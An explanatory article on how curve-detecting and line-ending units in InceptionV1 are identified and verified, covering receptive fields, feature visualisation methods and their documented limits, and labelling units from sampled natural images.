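# Identifying and verifying curve and line-ending units in trained vision networks

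## What a curvature-selective unit is and what must be shown about it

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a label through a stack of layers, each of which computes on the output of the layer below. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers until the labels come out right, and nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should compute. Researchers who record activity inside these networks still find units that respond to things a person can name, and curves are among the best documented. A curve detector is a unit that responds strongly to a contour that bulges in one preferred direction. Most of the detailed evidence concerns ten such units in a single layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*.

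### What a unit computes

The basic operation is to slide a filter, a small grid of numbers called weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every pixel under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products. Take a 3×3 filter whose columns hold −1, 0 and +1. Over a patch that is dark (0) in its left column and bright (1) in the other two, the sum is 3. Over an even grey patch it is 0, because the positive and negative weights cancel, and over the mirror image of the first patch it is −3. The sum therefore measures how well the patch matches a vertical edge with its bright side on the right.

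Applying one filter at every position in an image produces a new image made of the filter's responses. MIT's lecture notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) call each of these images a channel. According to the notes, vision researchers used to spend much of their time designing banks of filters by hand. In a trained network, training sets the weights instead. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, with the same weights at every image position. Much of the literature calls it a neuron.

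Above the first layer, a filter covers a small patch of positions in many channels at once. The weighted sum at position p is

z(p) = b + Σ w(c, d) · x(c, p + d)

where c runs over the channels of the layer below, d runs over the places in the filter's grid, x is the response of channel c at the given place, w is the weight, and b is a constant called the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit's output is max(0, z): positive sums pass unchanged and negative sums become zero. The name for this last step is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and Szegedy and colleagues placed one after every convolution. A researcher can still read off the pre-activation, and so tell a patch that merely failed to excite the unit from one that strongly inhibited it.

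A unit high in the stack has no direct contact with the pixels, but a definite patch of the image can affect it at each position. That patch is its receptive field. For a single path through the network, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

with kₗ the width of the filter in layer l and s the stride, the number of positions the filter moves between one reading and the next. Each stride above 1 makes every later filter cover more of the image. Where several paths lead to the same unit and stay aligned, the widest path sets the size.

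### Curvature and orientation

The curvature of a contour at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. The rim of a clock face with a radius of 60 pixels has a curvature of 1/60, or about 0.017 per pixel. The rim of a coin with a radius of 15 pixels has four times that curvature, and a straight line has a curvature of zero.

The orientation of a curve is the direction in which the arc bulges. If 0 degrees points right and angles increase anticlockwise, a closing parenthesis has an orientation of 0 degrees, an arch 90, the letter C 180 and the letter U 270. Curve orientations span 360 degrees but line orientations only 180, because a half turn leaves a line unchanged but turns an arch into a U. A complete circle contains arcs of every orientation, which is one reason to distinguish circle detectors from curve detectors.

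*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the preferred radius of InceptionV1's main curve detectors as around 60 pixels. Their receptive fields are at most 91 pixels wide, too small for a whole circle of that radius. They can fit an arc of about 100 degrees, a little over a quarter of the circle, whose midpoint is some 21 pixels from the straight line between its ends. The paper also rules out several kinds of unit that might be mistaken for curve detectors, both those that respond to lines or sharp corners and those that use curves to detect something larger, such as a spiral or an S-shape. Line-ending units, which respond more to a line that stops inside the receptive field than to one that runs through it, must also be distinguished from curve detectors, because a line that bends away, like one that ends, no longer continues straight ahead.

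### The early layers of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories, none of which is a curve. The filter sizes and unit counts below come from Szegedy and colleagues. The receptive fields follow from the formula above, adjusted for the pooling steps between layers, which keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

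| Layer | Largest filter | Units | Receptive field, in pixels | Shape-related units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 7 | oriented edges |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 11 | edges, with tolerance for position |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 19 | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| 3a | 5×5 | 256 | up to 59 | fuller curves, small circles, triangles |
| 3b | 5×5 | 480 | up to 91 | the ten curve detectors, spirals, object boundaries |
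| 4a | 5×5 | 512 | up to 171 | curved parts of objects |

Most conv2d0 units respond either to a contrast of colours or to an edge at one angle and position, with a particular side bright. The edge units resemble Gabor filters, striped patterns that engineers had long used to detect edges, and tend to come in pairs that are negatives of each other. A conv2d1 unit adds up several edge units with similar angles, often including both members of a pair, so it still responds when the edge shifts slightly or its bright and dark sides swap.

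In conv2d2 the filters join edges from neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its units prefer a single long line, and a few prefer a very small arc or a set of nested arcs. Curve units in 3a respond to a single larger arc, but they also respond weakly to an arc that bulges the opposite way. The ten curve units in 3b don't have this second response. Olah and colleagues found that these ten are built mainly from earlier line and curve units, and that they feed into units for more complex shapes and for three-dimensional form.

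In layer 4a, "curve" becomes a less accurate description of what the units detect. Unit 4a:406 (layer 4a, channel 406) at first seems to detect upward-bulging arcs, but it also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Whether to call it a detector of tilted circles or of crockery is partly a matter of judgement.

The structure of 3b affects how its weights should be read. The layer consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton (2024) reports in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that earlier work found the curve detectors concentrated in the 5×5 branch. That branch first compresses the 256 channels of 3a into 32, then applies a ReLU, then its 5×5 filters. Each curve unit there thus has 800 weights of its own (5 × 5 × 32) and produces 784 responses per image, on a 28×28 grid whose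 points lie 8 pixels apart. To display weights running directly from 3a to 3b, Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps together and, as they acknowledged, ignored the ReLU between them.

### Why an old network remains the reference case

Researchers study InceptionV1 because much is already known about it, not for its accuracy. The five layers up to 3b hold only 1,056 units, few enough that researchers have sorted them all into provisional groups, and the curve detectors are close enough to the input that one can trace each connection back to the pixels. An ensemble of seven versions won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, with the right category missing from its first five guesses on 6.67% of images. For a single version shown each image once, the error rate was about 10%. Later networks are far more accurate.

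Gorton considered the curve detectors probably the best characterised neurons in InceptionV1, and so used them to test sparse autoencoders, which had shown promise on language models. Researchers can check a new method by seeing whether it recovers these known detectors, a check that few other networks allow. But they must all study the same network. Gorton found that a version of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a software library for visualising units, differed slightly from the original in one normalisation layer, which significantly changed the model's behaviour.

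It is less certain how far findings about ten units carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in models trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. Curve detectors are probably common, but the evidence does not show that the units in those networks work in the same way or are equally selective.

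### The dispute over meaningful units

Curve detectors received this much attention because researchers disagreed about whether individual units have describable meanings. Standard accounts of deep learning present a hierarchy in which edges combine into parts and parts into objects, and many papers had reported units that seemed to fit it. Olah and colleagues also cite work that challenges this account. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture, and Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 that models built on collections of local features come surprisingly close to such networks in performance. Other researchers argued that the meaningful units matter less than the uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread the units they thought they understood.

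Not all of these objections threaten curve detectors. A network that decides mostly by texture may still contain units that detect curves, even if it makes little use of them. The objection that units are misread is a threat, because it applies to any unit that someone has labelled by looking at examples. Meta AI (2020) described a common way to interpret units, class selectivity, which is a unit's preference for one type of image, such as pictures of cats. It attributed the measure's popularity partly to its being intuitive. An intuitive label can still be wrong, and class selectivity cannot be measured for curves because ImageNet has no curve category.

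Olah and colleagues chose curves because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears and faces. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can present thousands of them with known radius and orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of another family of units in early vision, notes that biologists had already discovered curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. This precedent makes the finding plausible, but it may also lead researchers to accept the label "curve detector" too early.

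According to Olah and colleagues, part of the trouble was that people lacked clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. The claim "this unit detects curves" is ambiguous in the same way, and can mean at least four things.

### Four claims in one label

Causality is the claim that curves themselves drive the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany them. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379, the most closely studied of the ten, show clocks, and a unit that responded to dials or numerals would pick out many of the same photographs. Feature visualisation optimises an image step by step to raise the unit's response, so Olah and colleagues argue that whatever appears in the result is there because it increased the activation. Attribution divides a response among the inputs that produced it, which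 helps to show whether the curve or something else drove the response to a single photograph. Drawings of curves allow the unit to be tested with no clock in the image.

A unit could pass all of these tests and still respond only to thin white arcs of one radius on a black background. Generality is the claim that many kinds of curve excite the unit, whether gentle or tight, filled or outlined, in various colours and on various backgrounds. Drawn stimuli test this much better than photographs because the experimenter can change one property at a time, whereas the properties of photographs vary together. A general unit can still prefer one orientation, since the claim covers only curves that bulge in roughly the preferred direction.

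Purity is the claim that nothing unrelated to curves excites the unit. Such a claim would fail for a unit like 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no property that the three share, and they call such a unit polysemantic. Looking for a second meaning in a curve detector requires photographs that excite it weakly as well as those that excite it most, together with drawn angles and straight lines as near misses. A weak response to an angle is only slight evidence against purity, because the sides of an angle can each line up with part of an arc, but a weak response to fur would be stronger evidence.

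No finite set of images can fully establish purity, and Olah and colleagues conceded that their evidence did not rule out some rare second stimulus. The weights limit what that stimulus could be, since it has to reach the unit through them, but many of the smaller weights have no known role. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve units by hand, whose responses to drawn curves approximate those of the learned units over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the proposed mechanism is sufficient for detecting curves, but weaker evidence for purity, because the units were compared only on curves, which leaves untested what else the learned units respond to.

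The last claim is that the ten units form a family, meaning that they detect the same feature in different orientations and together cover the full circle. The test is to rotate an image that excites one unit and see whether another starts responding as the first stops. Olah and colleagues described the units as jointly spanning all 360 degrees. Gorton, however, found orientations to which no single unit responds, and sparse-autoencoder features, each spread over several units, that fill some of these gaps. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a member. The family is incomplete with single units alone, but closer to complete if combinations of units also count, as they would under superposition (the storing of features across several units at once).

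Even if all four claims are true, the network may not need its curve detectors. The classifier might lose no accuracy without a unit that responds only to curves. Only ablation, which removes or replaces the unit's activation and measures what changes, directly tests whether the network needs the unit.

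## Finding candidate units with feature visualisation

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 units, and a unit's index doesn't indicate whether it responds to curves. Feature visualisation is a quick way to make a shortlist. If an arc dominates the image optimised for a unit, that unit is a candidate curve detector. Researchers disagree about how much more the image can establish, and experiments since 2020 have lowered expectations.

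### Where to look

InceptionV1 has curve-selective units in four layers, conv2d2 to 4a, and the middle two, 3a and 3b, are the natural places to begin. In 3b, a researcher can go straight to the 5×5 branch. The layer concatenates its branches in a fixed order: 128 units with 1×1 filters, 192 with 3×3 filters, 96 with 5×5 filters and 64 that follow a pooling step. Counting from zero, the 5×5 branch runs from 3b:320 to 3b:415, which includes 3b:379.

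In an uncatalogued network, receptive-field size is a rough guide to which layers to search. A receptive field 20 pixels wide can hold only a tiny arc, and one several hundred pixels wide will often take in whole objects, so the layers in between are the most promising.

There is some reason to expect success outside InceptionV1. Besides the sightings in AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and models trained on scene photographs (Places365), Olah and colleagues saw a few low-level features recur in InceptionV3 and, repeatedly, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They explained that such evidence is only anecdotal because units in two networks can be highly correlated and still detect different things. For example, a fur texture detector would correlate with a dog body detector. A proper comparison would characterise the unit in each network separately and then show that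 the same pattern of weights produces it. The sightings did not include this comparison, so they justify looking for curve detectors in a new convolutional network, but not assuming that the units found there behave like 3b:379.

### How the optimisation works

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the method that Gorton and others later followed. The researcher first chooses whether to maximise the unit's response at a single position or its average response over all positions, called the channel objective. Maximising the response at a single position changes only the part of the image within that position's receptive field. The channel objective increases with a suitable arc at any position, so it tends to fill the image with arcs. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective. In either case, it is safer to maximise the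 pre-activation than the output, because the gradient is zero where the ReLU has set the output to zero.

The image starts as random noise. The network computes the chosen response a, and backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the adjustments to weights during training, gives the derivative of a with respect to each pixel. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move:

image ← image + η · ∂a/∂image

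where η sets the size of the step. After many such steps the response is far above its starting value.

The procedure doesn't work in this bare form, because the response climbs but the image fills with noise and fine patterns that don't occur in photographs. Some of this noise seems to come from pooling and from convolutions with a stride above 1, which create a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives. The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that mislead a classifier. Much of the rest of the method is meant to suppress this noise.

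One remedy is to have the optimiser adjust an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients are the strengths and positions of the waves that add up to the image. The method scales them so that broad structure changes more readily than fine detail. It also measures how colours vary together in the training photographs and removes that correlation. It is unclear whether these changes only speed up the optimisation or lead to a different result. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving very slowly with more steps, which suggests that it has not finished. However, the change of coordinates reduces the fine patterns even with every other safeguard turned off.

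Random transformations are another way to address the same problem. At every step the recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Unlike fragile patterns, robust shapes still excite the unit after these changes. The small range of rotation is important for curve units because a much wider one would favour images that excite the unit at several orientations, which would make its preferred orientation harder to identify.

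With both remedies in place, the recipe solves

maximise over z: the average over τ of a(τ(F⁻¹(w · z)))

where z holds the Fourier coefficients, w scales them by frequency, F⁻¹ turns them back into an image, and τ is a random transformation. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps of Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05.

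Researchers have tried stronger regularisation, meaning constraints that keep the image reasonable. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes noise but also discourages sharp edges, which is a problem when looking for a contour. Learned priors confine the search to images that a second network rates as realistic. They give the most photographic results but make it hard to tell which network produced which parts of the image. A prior trained on photographs could complete a clock face around an arc when the arc alone would have excited the unit.

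### Looking for a second preferred stimulus

A single optimised image shows one way of exciting the unit. To look for others, the recipe optimises several images at once and adds a diversity term that penalises them for resembling each other. For each image it computes a Gram matrix,

G(i, j) = Σ x(i, p) · x(j, p)

where x(i, p) is the response of channel i at position p in a chosen layer and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large when channels i and j respond strongly in the same places. The diversity term is

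D = − Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

summed over all pairs of different images a and b, with each matrix written out as one long list of numbers. The cosine is 1 for two matrices that differ only in scale and 0 for two that have nothing in common, so maximising D along with the activation pushes the images apart. Since the Gram matrix adds up over positions, moving an arc across the image hardly changes it. The images have to differ in content.

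Generating a diverse set of visualisations for a unit can change how it is interpreted. The ordinary visualisation of unit 4a:143 contains eyes and downward-curved edges, and looks like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards, which suggests that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to fur. For the polysemantic unit 4e:55, the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

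For the ten curve units in 3b, the diverse images still show curves. This is good evidence that no other kind of stimulus excites them about as strongly. It is weaker evidence against a modest second response, because an image that excites the unit much less may lose more in activation than it gains in diversity. *Feature Visualization* reports that the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and separate the images in ways that don't match natural categories.

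### Reading the image of a curve unit

The contour matters most in a feature visualisation. The direction of its bulge gives a provisional orientation, and a researcher can compare its radius with the roughly 60 pixels that the known 3b units prefer. The two sides of the arc often have bright, opposite hues, which reflect a preference for some change of colour across the boundary rather than for those particular colours. Short lines at right angles to the arc, an effect called combing, are common in these images and don't disqualify a candidate.

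A closed ring suggests a circle detector, a sharp bend suggests a corner detector, and several nested arcs suggest one of the small curve units in conv2d2. If separate images show arcs that bulge in two quite different directions, the unit may respond to both and needs its own label.

Minimising the unit's activation is also useful, because it finds the image that inhibits the unit most. Earlier units for the opposite orientation have inhibitory weights to the known curve detectors, so if the candidate is a curve detector, this image should contain arcs that bulge the other way. If it contains none, that is a reason to recheck the label.

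### Checking the copy of the network

These readings apply to the published work only if the researcher has the same network. The faulty layer that Gorton found in Lucent's InceptionV1 came from converting the model from TensorFlow, which the original studies used, to PyTorch. The layer performs local response normalisation, which divides each channel's response by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position. InceptionV1 applies it before layer 3a, so an error there changes the input to every curve unit in 3a and 3b. Gorton corrected the model and offered the fix to the library.

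Attractive pictures are a poor check on a conversion because a faulty one could still produce them. A better check is to feed the same photographs through the original and converted networks and compare their responses layer by layer.

Unit numbers also need care, because they depend on the copy of InceptionV1. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) note in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that the version used in the well-known studies has 204 units in the 3×3 branch of layer 4a, while the published design has 208. Every later unit in 4a therefore has a number four lower than the design implies. In a copy trained from scratch, unit 3b:379 could respond to a completely different feature.

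### Does the image show a cause?

Olah and colleagues argue that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the response. This causal claim is strongest for the bare procedure, whose images are unreadable. In a readable image, some of the content comes from the method used to make it. Each Fourier coefficient affects every pixel, so a change that raises the response in one place also leaves a trace elsewhere. The diversity term can add eyes, and a learned prior can add much more. These effects are unlikely to produce an arc that bulges the same way in image after image for the same unit, so the causal claim is fairly secure for the arc, but less so for the colours and finer detail.

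Feeding the finished visualisation back into the network confirms that its pattern is enough to produce a strong response. It doesn't show which part of the pattern is responsible, or whether the same part matters in an ordinary photograph, where the response is usually much smaller. Testing this requires changing the arc while keeping everything else the same.

### Predicting responses from the images

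If visualisations convey what drives a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its behaviour. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. On each trial, participants saw reference images for one unit, either optimised images or ImageNet photographs, and then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, to make the task as easy as possible. The first experiment covered 45 units and had ten participants, all familiar with neural networks. The second covered 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople.

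The optimised images helped participants, but photographs helped them more. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople in the second experiment. The advantage of photographs remained even for units chosen because their visualisations looked easy to interpret.

One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are meant to account for behaviour on natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't settle the causal question, because participants can succeed at this task by relying on correlations. For example, a participant who believed that 3b:379 detects clocks would often choose the right photograph.

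Much of the same group addressed this in a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square hidden. One square was placed where it reduced the unit's response most, and the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online, and the two first authors also did the task to estimate the best performance people could reach.

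| Task | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest images | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, same display | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one strongest image | not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, hidden squares | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

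Guessing would give 50% in every row. On the task with hidden squares, people did better with optimised images than with no references, but not significantly better than with photographs. The two first authors scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Simple rules did nearly as well as people. Choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible and choosing the copy whose hidden region had varied less each gave 63%. These results are the most direct evidence against the idea that optimised images give people special insight into causes.

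It is harder to say how far this applies to curve detectors. The first experiment by Borowski and colleagues included one unit from the 5×5 branch of 3b, number 390, and the second skipped 3b because it sampled every other layer. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units only from the 3×3 and pooling branches. Borowski and colleagues observed that the easier units seemed to have clear shapes or object parts in their images, which suggests that curve units would be easier than average. The hidden squares would also be a crude test of curve units, because a 90-pixel square covers almost the whole receptive field of a 3b unit. A participant would only have to find the curve, without knowing which of its properties mattered.

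In the second experiment, participants did better with nine reference images than with one, and better when they saw the weakest images along with the strongest. These results suggest that a single picture of an arc is the least informative way to display a candidate unit.

### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualisation could be completely wrong. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. The construction starts from an existing feather unit F and an existing doughnut unit D, and adds a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. With k a large constant, the rest amounts to

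B = max(0, D − k · E)
C = max(0, F − k · (1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and the new unit A copies the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A copies the doughnut unit. The trick works because optimised images look nothing like photographs at any stage of optimisation, and the classifier told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues applied the trick to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

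Another method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added components to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive except at those extreme activation levels. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody has reason to think that InceptionV1 contains a trap of this kind, and in an early layer the extra wiring would be visible in the weights. But the constructions show that a unit can respond to optimised images differently from how it responds to photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in the ordinary network. For units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, they compared the activity that the class's visualisation produced in every earlier layer with the activity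 that photographs of the class produced. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as alike as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as alike as photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

This result is serious for class visualisations, but it doesn't transfer directly to 3b, because the layers below 3b were responding to images optimised for a class, not a curve. A class visualisation can also differ from photographs in its edges and textures without being wrong, as Geirhos and colleagues accept for low-level features. A similar check on a curve unit would compare the activity in conv2d2 and 3a produced by its visualisation with that produced by photographs of matching curves, using photographs without such curves as the baseline. A low similarity score would mean that the optimised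 arc excites the unit through unusual activity in those earlier layers.

The third part of the work is a mathematical argument that assumes perfect feature visualisation, which gives the images that excite a unit most and least, along with the unit's responses to them. From those two responses alone, one can predict the midpoint for every other image and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting the images guarantees a smaller error, even if one knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. In general, one cannot even be sure whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

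Two units can have identical feature visualisations but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose two units take the same two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The first unit's response is 0.9 times the first input plus 0.1 times the second, and the second unit has these weights swapped. Both units reach their maximum response of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both inputs are 0, so their visualisations are identical. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the first unit responds at 0.9 and the second at 0.1.

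These worst-case results prove that some other function could share a unit's visualisation, not that trained networks tend to contain such functions. They do rule out treating the picture as a description of the unit without further evidence, though few users of the method would defend that. *Feature Visualization* had already warned that the technique would never be fully satisfactory alone, and Olah and colleagues offered it as one of seven arguments about curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues still consider it useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They recommend always combining it with other methods such as natural images, although other researchers have shown that those can also be manipulated.

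### Newer methods

The 2017 method works well on InceptionV1 but fails on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues traced this failure to the return of high frequencies. Images optimised for a vision transformer had far more energy in fine detail than photographs, a problem the researchers didn't see in older models such as VGG.

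Their method, MACO, separates each wave in the image into its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where r is the average magnitude over a set of natural images and φ is the phase. Only φ changes during optimisation. Edges depend heavily on how the waves line up, so the method can still draw a contour, but it cannot pile up energy in fine detail. It needs only two kinds of random alteration, cropping and added noise. It also averages the derivatives collected along the way into a map of which parts of the image mattered most. For a curve unit that map could be useful, since the fixed magnitudes oblige the method to put some texture into the image even where the unit needs none.

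MACO makes recent networks easier to search, and Fel and colleagues used it to produce images for individual channels inside a transformer as well as for classes. However, they compared it with earlier methods using scores that apply only to classes, so the scores don't show that it represents an early unit more faithfully. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents MACO as the modern form of feature visualisation, and attributes the limited use of earlier methods to their reliance on tricks. MACO removes many of those tricks, but it still searches for a maximum, so it is subject to the mathematical limits on any method that does.

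### What an arc in the image licenses

If repeated runs for a unit produce arcs that bulge the same way, with and without the diversity term, the researcher can shortlist the unit as a possible curve detector and note a provisional orientation. If other units in the same layer produce similar images at other orientations, they may all belong to a family. Failing to find an arc is weaker evidence, because a unit may help represent curves only in combination with others, and a search through single units would miss it.

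A feature visualisation shows the stimulus that excites a unit most, but not how selective the unit is. It does not show, for example, the weak second response that distinguishes the curve units in 3a from those in 3b. It also does not show how quickly the response falls as the arc rotates or flattens, or whether a straight edge would excite the unit almost as much.

Feature visualisation cannot distinguish curve units from line-ending units, because an image of a unit's best stimulus does not show how the unit responds to a line that continues.

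## Labelling a unit from the natural images that activate it

To learn what usually excites a unit, not just what excites it most, a researcher runs many photographs through the network, records the unit's response at each position, and looks at the patches that produced the responses. A common shortcut is to look only at the ten or twenty patches with the strongest responses and name the unit after what they have in common. This could easily mislabel unit 3b:379, because so many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks.

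### What the strongest images leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 0.258% of the total change on average, and for 0.054% in the first layer. If every photograph contributed equally, 15 would account for 0.03%. The tenth of the photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 12% of the change in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

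These figures probably understate the importance of strong responses in a curve unit. The total adds up the sizes of all the changes, whether they helped or hurt, so thousands of tiny and perhaps accidental changes can outweigh a few large ones. Oikarinen and Weng also ranked photographs by a channel's average response over the whole image, which a widespread texture raises more than a single clear arc does. Even so, fifteen photographs are a very small sample of a unit's behaviour.

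A unit's weaker responses can also come from different things than its strongest ones. One unit late in the same ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Another responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore divided each unit's activations into clusters and searched for a logical combination of concepts, such as "cat or dog", to describe each cluster.

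*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier. Masking the highest activations did not shift the predictions far more than masking the rest. This indicates that networks use activations of every size, so weak activations may not be safe to ignore when labelling a unit. The same work also ran the clustering method on networks with random weights to identify labels that reflect no specialised behaviour. A description of a unit's weakest responses may therefore be accurate without describing anything the unit learned.

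### Sampling the whole range

The images that activate a unit most strongly can make it seem more consistent than it is. To avoid this, Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew images at random from each. Drawing at random from the whole dataset would not work, because a curve unit does not activate at most positions in most photographs.

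For a unit in 3b, each example should be a crop no larger than the receptive field and centred on the position that produced the response. A viewer who sees the whole photograph will notice a clock, even though the unit's receptive field may have covered only part of its rim. Extending the intervals below zero, using the pre-activation, is also useful because the crops that inhibit a unit most can be as informative as those that excite it.

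Sampling equally from activation intervals of equal width gives rare strong responses as many examples as common weak ones. This makes the rare responses easier to inspect, but it distorts proportions. If half of the sampled crops show curves, the share of the unit's responses that are to curves may not be half. To estimate that share, the researcher has to weight each interval by how often the unit's responses fall in it.

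### Hand-labelling the images of 3b:379

The most detailed study of this kind concerns 3b:379. Across ImageNet, the unit's pre-activation averages about −200 and rises above zero in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the distribution is close to exponential. Each equal increase in activation divides the frequency by roughly the same factor, so strong responses are very rare.

The researchers first drew crops at random from across the range and found a steady progression.

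| Pre-activation | What the crops typically show |
|---|---|
| strongly positive | curves much like the unit's optimised image |
| weakly positive | imperfect curves, too flat or slightly off in orientation |
| near zero | straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees off |

The bottom row is hard to explain if the unit detects clocks. A clock's rim contains arcs of every orientation, so a unit that detects curves of one orientation should respond strongly at one part of the rim and be inhibited at another. A clock detector would have no obvious reason to treat the two parts so differently.

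One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He took a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation and sorted them into four classes. A "curve" had roughly the orientation of the optimised image and crossed most of the crop. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having its arc interrupted by an angle. An "opposing curve" differed from the preferred orientation by more than 45 degrees, and an "unrelated" image had no curve. The classes separated cleanly by activation, and images that strongly activated the unit were reliably curves.

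At lower activations the match was looser. Many images that he had classed as unrelated still activated the unit.

### How much the strong responses count

Weighting each band by its natural frequency makes the result look much worse. Strong activations are too rare to see on the plot, and most of the images classed as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. A sceptic could conclude that 3b:379 misses most curves.

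This is also why the researchers gave no precision–recall curve, the usual way to score a detector. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on curves, and recall is the share of all curves on which it fires. Computing recall requires counting the curves the unit missed, which are scattered among the huge number of crops on which it barely fires. Suppose one in 1,000 of those crops contains a real curve, and the labeller wrongly sees a curve in one of every 100. The labeller would then record about ten false curves for every real one, and the recall figure would mostly reflect those mistakes.

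The argument is sound for recall but not for precision, because precision depends only on crops where the unit fired. The plot of classes against activation already approximates precision at each activation level. The number of clear curves in ordinary photographs that fail to excite the unit remains unknown.

Alternatively, the researchers weighted each activation by its size multiplied by its frequency, which is its contribution to the unit's expected value. Suppose an activation of 1 occurs in 9% of cases, an activation of 20 occurs in 0.5%, and the unit is at 0 otherwise. The weak activations contribute 1 × 0.09 = 0.09 to the average and the strong ones 20 × 0.005 = 0.10. If all of the strong activations and none of the weak ones were to curves, curves would account for about 5% of the firings by count but 53% by expected value.

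For real data, the share that belongs to class c is

share(c) = Σ f(b) · m(b) · q(b, c) / Σ f(b) · m(b)

where b runs over the bands above zero, f(b) is the fraction of cases in the band, m(b) is the average activation there, and q(b, c) is the fraction of its labelled images in class c. In an exactly exponential distribution, the strongest 19% of firings would supply half of the expected activation.

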